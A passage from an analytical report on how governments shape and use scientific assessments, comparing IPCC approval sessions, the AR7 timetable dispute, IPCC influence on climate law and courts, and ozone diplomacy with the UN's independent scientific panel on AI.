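The approval process strengthened the most important sentence of the 2021 summary. The authors had proposed that "human influence has warmed the climate system". Luxembourg, supported by other European countries, Jamaica, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, asked for the human cause to be called unequivocal, while Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed this. The authors agreed that the evidence justified the word and applied it to the warming of the atmosphere, ocean and land, where the human role was clearest. Saudi Arabia objected again. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a co-chair of the working group, replied that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the Saudi delegation accepted it after a small editorial change.

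Other edits made the text less informative. One draft caption described fossil fuels as a source of carbon dioxide emissions. Saudi Arabia said that sources lay outside the working group's mandate. Masson-Delmotte pointed out that governments had approved a chapter outline that included sources, and that the previous assessment had covered them. The final caption still leaves out fossil fuels, which doesn't make it false but removes the main cause of emissions from the description of the figure.

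Some changes shifted attention from one group of countries to another. A draft figure's message was that future emissions determine additional warming, which put the burden on countries whose emissions are still growing. The approved version adds that "past and future" carbon dioxide emissions dominate total warming, which also draws attention to the countries that industrialised first. Both statements are accurate, and the second is arguably more complete.

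Bargaining can also make a paragraph less informative for everyone. African and small island states wanted a paragraph on extreme weather to include meteorological drought, a shortage of rain, as well as agricultural and ecological drought. The authors offered an extra sentence. After a long debate about why meteorological drought was separated from the other kinds, the approved paragraph did not mention drought at all, although the countries got the term into a different paragraph.

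In a better-known case of cutting, governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the mitigation summary of the fifth assessment. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed how much of the recent growth in emissions had come from middle-income economies. Several developing countries objected, with negotiations on what became the Paris Agreement already under way, and governments cut the figures from the summary but left them in the longer report. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained to the volume's co-chairs that delegates had removed almost three-quarters of the summary's text on his subject, because any passage that made even one government uncomfortable had to be cut.

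Some of the volume's authors later argued about the episode in the journal *Science*. Some saw it as political interference with evidence. Others replied that the figures had never been neutral, because any way of grouping countries suggests who is responsible, and present income is a poor guide to a country's emissions over the past century. Both points can be true. The authors could have addressed the second point by printing two groupings side by side, but the consensus rule made it easier to leave the groupings out.

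Developing countries and oil exporters are not the only governments that weaken IPCC summaries. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, on the 2023 summary of the whole sixth assessment, lists the United States with China and Saudi Arabia among the major emitters and fossil fuel producers that succeeded in softening the summary's message. EcoWatch relied on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which it describes as the only media outlet allowed to observe the negotiations. Readers can therefore at least find out which country asked for which change. The Panel's members also negotiated their text, but outsiders have no comparable record of what they cut.

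The two bodies differ most on review and approval, and hardly at all on recommendations:

| | IPCC | The Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments approve an outline of each report | The UN resolution sets a broad subject, and members choose the topics |
| Authors | 234 authors and review editors for the 2021 physical science volume | 40 members |
| Outside review | Three rounds, with 78,007 comments on that volume | Wider consultation left until after the preliminary report |
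| Government approval | Summary line by line; chapters accepted as a whole | None |
| Confidence language | Graded scales for confidence and likelihood | No common scale |
| Conflict rules | Policy since 2011; a committee reviews confidential disclosures | Disclosure to the UN; no individual declarations in the report |
| Length of cycle | Six to seven years | One year |
| Power to recommend | None | None |

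### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments can also influence an assessment by controlling its timetable and budget. The IPCC began its seventh assessment in July 2023, but its member governments still have not agreed when to publish the three main volumes. *Q&A* (2026), from the specialist climate publication Carbon Brief, reports that talks in Addis Ababa in October 2026 were the sixth session in a row to fail. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended the meeting and called it a "profound disappointment".

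The argument is about the global stocktake, a review under the Paris Agreement of what countries have collectively done about climate change. The second stocktake ends at a UN summit in late 2028, and governments are meant to use it when they set new emissions targets. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes out by then. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) names Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among those resisting. They say more time would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviewing and allow more countries to take part.

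The countries resisting the faster schedule have reasonable arguments. The IPCC selected authors only in August 2025, so they would have two years and nine months to finish a first volume by May 2028. Authors had three and a half years for the 2021 volume, though that period included the pandemic. Officials in a small ministry would also have to review three long drafts at almost the same time. But small island states, which have some of the smallest ministries, want the faster schedule. A climate envoy from one Pacific island state called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries kept delaying science that could save lives.

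The proposals are close together, considering how long the dispute has lasted. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out the four options still under discussion in Addis Ababa. Under all four, the physical science volume would appear in April or May 2028. The mitigation volume, which bears most directly on what governments should be doing, would appear in September 2028 under the fastest option and July 2029 under the slowest. Even the September date would be too late for the technical phase of the stocktake, which ends in June 2028, and in time only for the political talks at the end.

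The deadlock over the budget was more dangerous, because the IPCC faced an abrupt loss of funding at the end of December. Countries had left Addis Ababa without agreeing on money for the rest of the cycle. They agreed on a budget for 2027 at an online session that ended on 4 December, but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea had warned that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later date have largely got it by not agreeing to a timetable. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, told *Le Figaro* that the IPCC could continue its work, but "under very difficult conditions".

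No government can delay the Panel's reports in this way, because the UN resolution requires one every year and does not ask member states to agree on a date. Governments can still withhold funding or let the Panel's mandate lapse, but a single government would find either much harder to bring about than a delay at the IPCC.

### Should governments approve the science?

When Bengio presented the preliminary report, he told reporters that truth and preferences are different kinds of things, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. According to the United Nations transcript, he said people who had seen such wrangling had advised the Panel to keep its science separate from policy. Ressa added that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it prescribed nothing.

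Their answers treat two kinds of separation as one. The first is the refusal to make recommendations. The IPCC and the Panel share it, so it cannot explain why the IPCC has more trouble with governments. It may even add to the trouble, because delegates can object to a description they dislike by calling it prescriptive. China and Saudi Arabia opened the 2021 session by insisting that the summary must not be prescriptive, and India used the same rule to have the "core" emissions scenarios renamed "illustrative" ones. The Panel differs from the IPCC in the second kind of separation, which is that governments have no control over the text.

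The record of approval sessions only partly supports Bengio on that second kind. Distortion at the IPCC usually happens by omission. Delegates removed the income groups in 2014 and references to fossil fuels in 2021, but they can't easily insert something false, because the authors can refuse unsupported wording. The word "unequivocal" entered the summary because governments asked for it. Political bargaining can make a finding clearer if the evidence is strong and enough delegations want it stated plainly.

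The case for having governments approve a report is that they otherwise remain free to dispute its findings. IPCC approval is not legally binding, but it makes the findings harder to dispute. After August 2021, Saudi Arabia could not tell other negotiators that the human role in warming was in doubt without contradicting a sentence it had accepted. It could still argue about cost, fairness, or which countries should act first.

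Governments have nonetheless distanced themselves from the IPCC's work. In October 2018 they approved the summary of an IPCC special report they had requested on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at climate talks in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. The United States also pulled out of the IPCC's session in Hangzhou in early 2025, a few days before it began (Mohite 2025, *Between urgency and inclusion*).

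For AI, the drawbacks of government approval would currently outweigh the benefits. Agreed sentences are most useful in a negotiation where one side can hold the other to them, and the Global Dialogue is not due to produce anything stronger than "common understandings". Requiring consensus would also give a veto to the United States, which objects to the Panel's existence. Even without a hostile member, a two-week approval session for every annual report would take time that the authors need to assess the evidence. Without approval, however, the United States or any other government can dismiss an unwelcome finding as the opinion of 40 individuals.

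That balance would change if governments negotiated binding rules on AI, because they would need facts that none of them could dispute partway through the talks. Morse, Trager and Lall's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) offers one way to prepare. It suggests an annual report that a council of governments could amend, and twice-yearly reports that expert working groups would publish without government approval. Readers could then compare the experts' reports with the one the council had approved.

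A more modest change would be to adopt the IPCC's review process without government approval of the text. The Panel could send a draft to outside experts and all 193 member states, publish their comments and its replies, and keep the final decision on every sentence. Governments would be less committed to the result than they are at the IPCC, but a government that had seen a finding in draft and raised no objection would find it harder to reject later. Outside reviewers would probably also have caught the discrepancies between the preliminary report's summary and its body. The Panel would need to limit the length of comments strictly, because 40 unpaid members with a yearly deadline could not answer anywhere near 78,000 comments.

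## Did the IPCC change what governments did?

The IPCC published its first report in 1990, so its record covers 36 years of government decisions, compared with five months for the Panel. Since 1990, governments have agreed three climate treaties and passed many national climate laws, while the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions have grown by more than half. None of this shows what the IPCC itself contributed, though its supporters tend to cite the treaties and sceptics the emissions.

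### Why influence is hard to measure

To measure the IPCC's influence, researchers would have to compare what governments did with what they would have done if the IPCC had not existed. They have no comparison group, because almost every country belongs to the IPCC and the few that don't can still read its reports.

Without the IPCC, governments would still have had climate science from conferences and their national academies. In 1979, experts at a conference in Geneva thought it plausible that rising carbon dioxide would warm the atmosphere, and in 1985 scientists from 29 countries reached a firmer conclusion in Villach, Austria. The International Court of Justice recounts both meetings in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The IPCC added a single assessment that nearly all governments had commissioned and accepted, so its influence is the difference that assessment made.

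The timing of climate treaties is weak evidence that IPCC reports caused them, because governments like to have the reports ready before major negotiations. A treaty would often follow a report even if no negotiator had read it. In De Pryck and Hulme's *Part V* (2022), the section on influence in a scholarly book about the IPCC, the social scientists Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist reject the popular story that each report produced the next big agreement. The dates do not always fit that story either. In April 1995, governments meeting in Berlin decided to negotiate what became the Kyoto Protocol, eight months before the IPCC finished the second report, which supposedly led to it.

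Some evidence is stronger than timing alone. An official document may cite an IPCC finding, although officials also cite findings to justify choices they have already made. A government may change a decision soon after a report, which is stronger evidence if it had said beforehand that it would wait for the report. Negotiators may explain what persuaded them, but scientists and diplomats who took part have an interest in believing that their work mattered. Kari De Pryck, one of the book's editors, has argued that people claim the IPCC's effect on policy more often than they show it, and that the claim is part of how the IPCC sees itself.

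### Putting climate change on the agenda

In 1990 the IPCC's scientists wrote that they were certain human emissions were increasing greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and that this would warm the planet. They could not yet detect the effect unequivocally in temperature records and thought that would take a decade or more. That December, the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate treaty. Governments signed the treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992.

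Shardul Agrawala, who studied the IPCC's early history, made the strongest claim for its influence when he argued in 1998 that neither the UN climate convention nor the Kyoto Protocol would have been possible without it. According to Lidskog and Sundqvist, other researchers replied that too many things besides knowledge affect climate policy for anyone to separate cause from effect.

The IPCC's origins give a more specific reason to doubt that it led governments to a climate treaty. In December 1988, before the IPCC had assessed anything, the General Assembly declared climate change a "common concern of mankind" and endorsed the new body. The same resolution asked for advice on what a possible climate convention might contain. Governments were therefore already considering a treaty when they commissioned the IPCC's first report, and the IPCC itself was partly a result of their concern.

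The IPCC's 1990 assessment probably still affected how quickly governments agreed on a climate convention and how many joined. Oil exporters and small islands had taken part in it, and every country eventually signed the convention. Any influence on what the convention required is harder to find. The scientists had calculated that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall immediately by more than 60% to keep concentrations at their 1990 level. The United States opposed binding limits, and the convention asked developed countries only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, with no penalty for missing that goal.

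American policy in 2001 shows that stronger evidence can have little effect when a government objects to the cost of acting. In January the IPCC's scientists reported that most of the warming of the previous 50 years was likely due to greenhouse gases. In March President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol. His administration then asked the US National Academy of Sciences to check the IPCC's conclusions. The academy broadly agreed with them, but Bush still opposed the treaty. According to Carbon Brief, American opposition centred on the lack of limits for large developing countries such as China and India, an objection that no assessment of the physical science could have settled.

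### The 1.5°C aim

The IPCC has never recommended a limit on global warming, because it is not allowed to prescribe policy. The European Union adopted a limit of 2°C in 1996, and governments worldwide accepted it at Cancún in 2010. Small island states wanted 1.5°C, and at Cancún they secured a review of whether 2°C was low enough.

That review included the structured expert dialogue, a series of meetings between 2013 and 2015 in which negotiators questioned IPCC authors and other scientists directly. The two officials who ran it, one from Switzerland and one from China, reported in May 2015 that 2°C of warming should not be treated as safe. They said the science on 1.5°C was less robust, but advised governments to keep warming as low as possible. Seven months later, in the Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

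Carbon Brief's *COP24*, an account of the 2018 climate talks, quotes Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London, calling the dialogue "instrumental" in raising the agreement's ambition. Rogelj has worked on 1.5°C scenarios, so he is well informed but not neutral.

The main reason to doubt him is that the island states had campaigned for 1.5°C for years before the dialogue, which took place because they had demanded a review. By the time of the Paris summit, more than 100 countries supported the lower limit. They might have won the same wording without the scientists. But without the dialogue, their opponents would have found it easier to dismiss 1.5°C as an arbitrary number. It is reasonable to credit the scientists with strengthening a demand that others had made.

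After Paris, the order of science and policy reversed, because governments had already chosen an aim and now asked the IPCC what it would take to meet it. Lidskog and Sundqvist note that the IPCC had little research to assess, because few people had studied how to limit warming to 1.5°C. The request led researchers to produce the missing studies. In its special report of October 2018, the IPCC concluded that to meet the limit, carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero, where people remove as much carbon dioxide from the atmosphere as they add, around 2050.

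### Net zero and national law

Net-zero pledges now cover 88% of global emissions, according to the research group Net Zero Tracker. Impakter's *Why UN Climate Science Must Keep Shaping Global Climate Policy* cites that figure and credits the IPCC's 2018 report with moving Britain and France to put net zero by 2050 into law. The claim holds up well for Britain but less well for France, whose government had announced in July 2017, more than a year before the report, that it aimed to be carbon neutral by 2050. Sweden had also passed a net-zero law before the report. The IPCC gave governments a common date and a scientific reason for a goal that some had already adopted.

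Britain is probably the clearest case of an IPCC report changing a national law. The Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to take advice from an independent Climate Change Committee and then set carbon budgets, which are legal caps on the country's emissions over five years. The Act originally required a cut in emissions of 80% from 1990 levels by 2050. Ministers may change that target only if climate science or international law or policy has developed significantly.

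In April 2018 a British minister announced that the government would ask the committee to review the target once the IPCC had published its report on 1.5°C. The government made the request a week after publication. The committee recommended net zero in May 2019, drawing heavily on the IPCC's findings, and Parliament changed the law in June. Each step is publicly documented, and the government had committed to a review before it knew what the IPCC would conclude.

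Costs and politics had also changed since 2008. The committee estimated that net zero would cost 1% to 2% of national income a year by 2050, the same as Parliament had accepted for the 80% target, because clean technology had become so much cheaper. Climate protesters had blocked roads in central London that April, and the House of Commons had declared a climate emergency the day before the committee reported. Many of the protesters used the slogan that the world had 12 years left to act, which they had taken from the IPCC's report and which simplified its findings. Because the protests drew on the report, no study could neatly divide the credit between them.

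Emissions may fall after a law passes for reasons other than the law. Britain's emissions have fallen by about half since 1990, and the country met its first three carbon budgets. But power companies began replacing coal with gas in the 1990s, mainly because gas was cheaper, and a recession and a pandemic made the budgets easier to meet. The government's use of IPCC evidence is well documented, but its effect on emissions is much less certain.

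It is also unclear whether the idea that spread was a good one. Lidskog and Sundqvist criticise the 2018 report for relying on technologies to remove carbon dioxide from the air that nobody had tested on a large scale, and for giving little attention to economic and social change. A government can promise net zero in 2050 and count on future removals to make up for cuts it does not make now. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), whose yearly Emissions Gap Report compares countries' plans with the Paris goals, estimates that returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Whether this is possible is uncertain, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

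### Courts

Dutch courts have used IPCC findings to require their government to cut emissions by more than it had planned. In 2013 Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, and about 900 citizens sued the Netherlands. A court in The Hague ruled in June 2015 that the state had to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Existing policy would have cut them by about 17%. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019.

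The 25% came from the IPCC's 2007 volume on mitigation, which said developed countries would need to cut emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020 to have a reasonable chance of keeping warming to about 2°C. That range was in the full volume but not in the Summary for Policymakers, which governments had approved line by line. At climate talks in Bali in 2007, governments could not agree to put the range in their decision and settled for a footnote citing page numbers, but its lower end later became a legal minimum for one of them.

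The court also relied on later UN decisions that recognised the range, which the Netherlands had joined. The judges treated this repeated acceptance as a sign of wide international agreement. The state could hardly argue that a figure it had endorsed at the UN was too uncertain to apply at home. A litigant who cited the Panel's preliminary report would lack this advantage, because no government has accepted the report's text.

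The effect of the Urgenda order is also unusually easy to judge, because forecasts showed what the government would have achieved under its existing plans. To comply, the government closed a coal power station in Amsterdam at the end of 2019, years ahead of schedule. Dutch emissions in 2020 were just over 25% below 1990 levels, which met the target, but the state might have missed it without the pandemic and a mild winter.

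The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, took up the same subject after 132 states sponsored the General Assembly's request for an advisory opinion. IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States' Climate Obligations* recounts how 27 students from the University of the South Pacific started the campaign for it. On 23 July 2025 the judges unanimously concluded that international law requires states to protect the climate. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) counts this as the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the court's nearly 80 years. The judges stressed the IPCC's role in providing the best available science, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025).

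The IPCC's work meant the judges did not have to decide between rival experts on what causes climate change. But an advisory opinion binds nobody, and the court cannot make a large emitter comply. The opinion is more likely to affect a government's plans through national judges, who may cite it in cases where they can issue orders. So far there is no sign of a general change. Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026), a UN News article on UNEP's October 2026 report, states that the climate pledges countries had submitted since the previous year's report had "hardly made a difference" to projected warming.

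### Governments that refused

At the Katowice climate conference in December 2018, four governments refused to let the conference "welcome" the 1.5°C report. Alden Meyer of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, pointed out in *Science Group Deeply Alarmed by Efforts to Downplay IPCC Special Report* (2018) that governments had wanted the report to show them how to close the gap between their Paris pledges and their goals. Welcoming the report would have made it harder to ignore in the next round of pledges.

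The US State Department said it would "note" the report but not welcome it, because welcoming it would "denote endorsement", according to *200 countries in climate summit 'welcome' scientific report*. An American delegate said that US approval of the summary two months earlier "doesn't imply endorsement of the specific findings", the Bangladeshi news agency BSS reported. Ayman Shasly, a Saudi negotiator, told Carbon Brief that his government had been ready to adopt a text that negotiators had already agreed in private. The conference eventually welcomed the "timely completion" of the report and invited countries to use it.

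The American position weakens the case for government approval. If a government can accept every sentence of a summary in October and disown the findings in December, its approval commits it to very little. Still, the four governments objected to a verb and did not try to show that the findings were wrong. Approval seems to have limited the objections they could raise, but it does not seem to have made them more willing to act.

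The United States went further on 7 January 2026, when President Donald Trump ordered its withdrawal from the IPCC, the climate convention and 64 other bodies. JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) reports that the White House said many of them promoted "radical climate policies", global governance and ideological programmes at odds with US sovereignty and economic strength. The memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), also lists the United Nations University, which supplied the Panel's drafting staff.

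A country cannot formally leave the IPCC, because any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part. It can only stop attending meetings, nominating authors and contributing money. Carbon Brief found that the United States had already done all three in 2025. Losing US funding is serious, because the country has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, some $67 million. The loss of expertise is smaller, because other organisations nominated American scientists. 55 authors of the next three main volumes work at US institutions, and charities pay some of their travel costs. The US government will have no say over the wording of the summaries while it stays away.

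Agrawala regarded hostility to the IPCC as indirect evidence of its influence, since fossil fuel companies would not pay lobbyists to find faults in reports that had no effect. The argument has some merit, but a place on Trump's list does not prove influence, because the list also includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. The dispute over the timetable of the seventh assessment is better evidence. Bomzan reports that opponents of the faster schedule say aligning the reports with the 2028 review of climate action would politicise the science. Both sides evidently expect the reports to affect the talks, although they could be mistaken.

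### Emissions and projected warming

The IPCC's record also has to be judged against what happened to emissions, because governments did not create it to produce treaties for their own sake. The IPCC's 2022 mitigation volume estimated the world's 1990 emissions at about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts other greenhouse gases by their warming effect. UNEP puts 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

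Emissions grew about half as fast after 2015 as they had in the previous 25 years. Projected warming has also fallen. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for 3°C to 3.5°C of warming this century, according to *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, an article in the Vietnamese environmental magazine Tạp chí Môi trường. UNEP's latest projection under current policies is 2.8°C.

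| | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Annual emissions | About 38 billion tonnes in 1990 | 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025 |
| Average growth in emissions | 1.7% a year, 1990 to 2015 | 0.8% a year since 2016 |
| Projected warming under current policies | 3°C to 3.5°C in 2015 | 2.8°C in 2026 |
| Projected warming if countries keep their pledges | 2.3°C to 2.5°C in 2025 | 2.6°C in 2026 |

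Some of the fall in projected warming did not come from government action. UNEP's projection under current policies fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C between 2024 and 2025, but UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) attributes some of that year's progress to changes in method. The projection based on pledges then worsened in 2026, because the United States had left the Paris Agreement and UNEP had revised its estimates of past emissions. The Climate Action Tracker (CAT) makes its own projections, and NewClimate Institute's *CAT global update* reports little change in the outlook over four years.

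Countries also varied widely around these averages. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair. All these governments had access to the same IPCC reports, so the evidence alone cannot explain the difference. Wealth, growth and the fuels a country owns are likelier explanations.

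UNEP now considers it unavoidable that warming will exceed 1.5°C by more than a tenth of a degree. Scientists and island states had worked to include the 1.5°C aim in the Paris Agreement, but within 11 years of the agreement's adoption, that aim could no longer be met without at least a temporary overshoot.

### The IPCC's share

Working out how much the IPCC contributed to the slower growth in emissions first requires an estimate of how much climate policy has reduced them. The IPCC's 2022 mitigation volume cites two estimates. Studies of individual measures, such as carbon taxes and efficiency rules, add up to savings of at least 1.8 billion tonnes a year. A separate study of national climate laws estimated that they had reduced emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes. Those savings equal about 3% and 10% of today's global emissions.

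These estimates measure what policies achieved, whatever led governments to adopt them. To work out the IPCC's share, researchers would need to know how many of the laws would have passed without it, and nobody has a credible way to calculate that for more than a handful of cases. Britain's documents are unusually good, but even they show only why Parliament raised its target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero, not how much the change has reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

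Solar power also makes the IPCC's effect harder to judge, because a government may now build solar farms only to save money. UNEP reports that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s, mainly because Chinese manufacturers greatly expanded production. Their early customers included households and businesses in Germany, where a law passed in 2000 guaranteed a good price for solar electricity. Climate change was one motive for that law, but so was the opposition to nuclear power that had helped bring the Green Party into government. The IPCC was at most one influence on this early market, whose demand helped make solar power cheap.

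The IPCC may have contributed to some of this progress through the Paris Agreement. Bill Hare, who runs the research organisation Climate Analytics, says the agreement "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations" in *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, an Inside Climate News article republished by e-mc2.gr. If he is right, and if the IPCC's evidence strengthened the agreement, then the IPCC deserves part of the credit. Both claims are uncertain, and the conclusion is less certain than either because it depends on both. The evidence supports some effect on emissions but is not enough to estimate its size.

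### Which decisions moved

Governments used IPCC findings most readily when they had already agreed to act and needed a number or a date. The IPCC offered figures that no party to the argument had invented for its own benefit. Britain used them to replace one long-term target with another, and Dutch judges used them to set a minimum cut in emissions. At the Dubai climate summit in December 2023, governments copied figures from the IPCC's sixth assessment into their joint decision, which recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C required emissions to fall by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019.

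The IPCC had much less effect on decisions about who should bear the cost. Dubai was the first summit at which all governments called for a move away from fossil fuels, 33 years after the IPCC's first report. The pledges countries have made since then would reduce emissions by only 11% to 15% from 2025 levels by 2035, even if every government kept its word. Delegates had always had evidence about where carbon dioxide comes from, but countries that sold oil or relied on coal had more to lose than others, and UN climate talks need consensus.

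Some scholars blame the IPCC's caution. David Victor, a political scientist who was a senior author of the fifth assessment, argued in 2015 that the IPCC had become largely irrelevant to climate policy because it sought consensus and avoided controversy. Lidskog and Sundqvist want it to advise governments, since the Paris Agreement leaves each country to choose its own measures. Better comparisons of policies would help a finance minister who wants to cut emissions cheaply, but they would have done little to change the American decision of 2001 or the votes of oil exporters, because those governments understood what cutting emissions would involve and did not want to do it.

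## Why were some scientific assessments acted on and others not?

In September 1987 governments agreed to halve the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, because scientists suspected them of destroying the ozone layer. The evidence against CFCs was weaker than the evidence on global warming was in 2001, when the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol. Governments therefore need something besides good evidence before they act, and social scientists disagree about what that is.

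### Four explanations

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, draw on several years of case studies, from global climate reports to advice for Zimbabwean farmers. They conclude that an assessment affects decisions only if its users find it credible, relevant to a choice they face, and fair to their interests. Users can judge the same report differently. One case study found that global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries. The researchers had expected the content of reports to matter most, but found that trust depended more on how scientists and officials worked together before and after publication. On this account, an assessment will fail if users distrust it or receive it too late for their decision, and even meeting all three conditions does not guarantee influence.

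Peter Haas, a political scientist, gives more weight to experts than to their reports. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), he credits the CFC controls to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who agree on the science, share policy goals and have access to governments. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a diagram of this network, includes academic chemists, a NASA physicist and Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the American negotiators. If Haas is right, governments are likely to act sooner where such experts hold official posts or advise officials.

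Daniel Sarewitz doubts that evidence can settle a dispute between people who want different things. *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) compares environmental disputes with the American presidential election of 2000, when either candidate could have won Florida, and so the presidency, depending on which spoiled ballots counted. Courts and officials produced a winner in 36 days, and most Americans accepted him. Sarewitz thinks a team of statisticians and engineers would have taken longer and persuaded fewer people. Nature is even more complicated than an election, so each side in an environmental dispute can usually find sound research to support its position, and further studies give both sides more to argue with. He expects science to help only after politicians have openly settled their goals. Pielke, a political scientist who shares much of this view,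 adds that a new policy option can break a stalemate when more evidence cannot.

The simplest explanation is that governments act when action is cheap and few parties have to agree. *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) calls ozone depletion a "tame" problem, one with a recognisable solution, and climate change a "wicked" one, which governments can manage but never finish solving. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that the benefits of ending CFC production were so large relative to the cost that rich countries could afford to pay poorer ones to take part.

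### Ozone: a law that did not wait for certainty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, published the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer in June 1974. CFCs are so stable that they can reach the stratosphere intact. Sunlight there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, where it can cause skin cancer. In 1974, nobody had measured any such loss of ozone.

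The US Congress held its first hearings that December. Pielke and Betsill (1997), in *Policy for science for policy*, argue that Congress's most important decision was to settle in advance how the government would respond to later findings. A law passed in August 1977 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance whose effect on the ozone layer "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare", so the agency did not need proof of harm.

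Regulators first banned most CFC spray cans, which were easy to replace. The ban took effect in December 1978, under a separate law, and companies switched to pump sprays, roll-on deodorants and other gases. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration, foams and solvents was harder. In 1979 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, estimated that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25%, whatever the price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the maximum at 50%. Supporters of deeper cuts could not show that they were possible, because the chemical companies held most of the technical knowledge.

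The EPA acknowledged the danger in October 1980 and called for a freeze on CFC production, but Ronald Reagan won the presidency a month later and his appointees did not pursue the freeze. In 1982 the National Academy reported that the threat was somewhat smaller than scientists had thought. Two members of Congress had already tried to remove the duty to regulate, and the report helped their case, but other members stopped them.

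That duty gave an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, grounds to sue the EPA in November 1984 for failing to act on a danger it had acknowledged. Some in the agency had wanted to withdraw the 1980 notice, but they would have had to defend that decision in court with evidence that CFCs were harmless, and none existed. Early in 1985 a new head of the EPA agreed to negotiate. The eventual settlement committed the agency to more research, a series of workshops and support for an international agreement.

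The discovery of the ozone hole increased the urgency of talks that had already started, though popular accounts often give it the credit for the international response. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* names it as one of two catalysts for that response, along with the 1974 research. British scientists first reported the hole in May 1985, announcing that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% the previous October. By then the EPA had agreed to settle, and governments had adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs.

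### A treaty before the cause was clear

The American delegation then pressed for the elimination of CFCs. It had a commercial reason to do so, because US companies complained that their European competitors were not subject to the spray-can ban. Only a few governments had producers to protect. According to Grundmann, five firms in the United States, Germany, Britain and France dominated world production.

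Benedick recalled that the science "remained speculative" throughout the negotiations. Successive computer models contradicted one another, and measurements did not show the ozone loss that theory predicted over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. Governments nevertheless signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Three months later, when the EPA proposed rules to carry out the treaty, it still "assumed that the ozone hole is not related to CFCs".

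The original text of the Montreal Protocol (1987) also made the 50% cut the default. It would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, voted against it in the light of new assessments. Opponents therefore had to build a large majority and could not block the cut by pointing to uncertainty alone.

### DuPont changes its position twice

In 1986 the American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, broke with the rest of the industry and supported an international limit on the growth of emissions, but not deep cuts. According to Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone treaties, DuPont and other US firms "screamed bloody murder" when the negotiators went further.

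The second change came in March 1988. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone was declining worldwide, not only over Antarctica. Within weeks DuPont announced that it would support a complete end to CFC production. Its managers said the evidence had persuaded them.

Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, thinks this is only part of the explanation. Scientists agreed that ozone was falling but had not conclusively established why, and most companies that used CFCs still said the 1987 treaty was a reasonable compromise. DuPont could have said the same, but it chose to back a phase-out, partly because it hoped to work with governments on an orderly timetable. It was also well placed to sell the replacements, having spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and committed over $75 million more in 1988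 and 1989.

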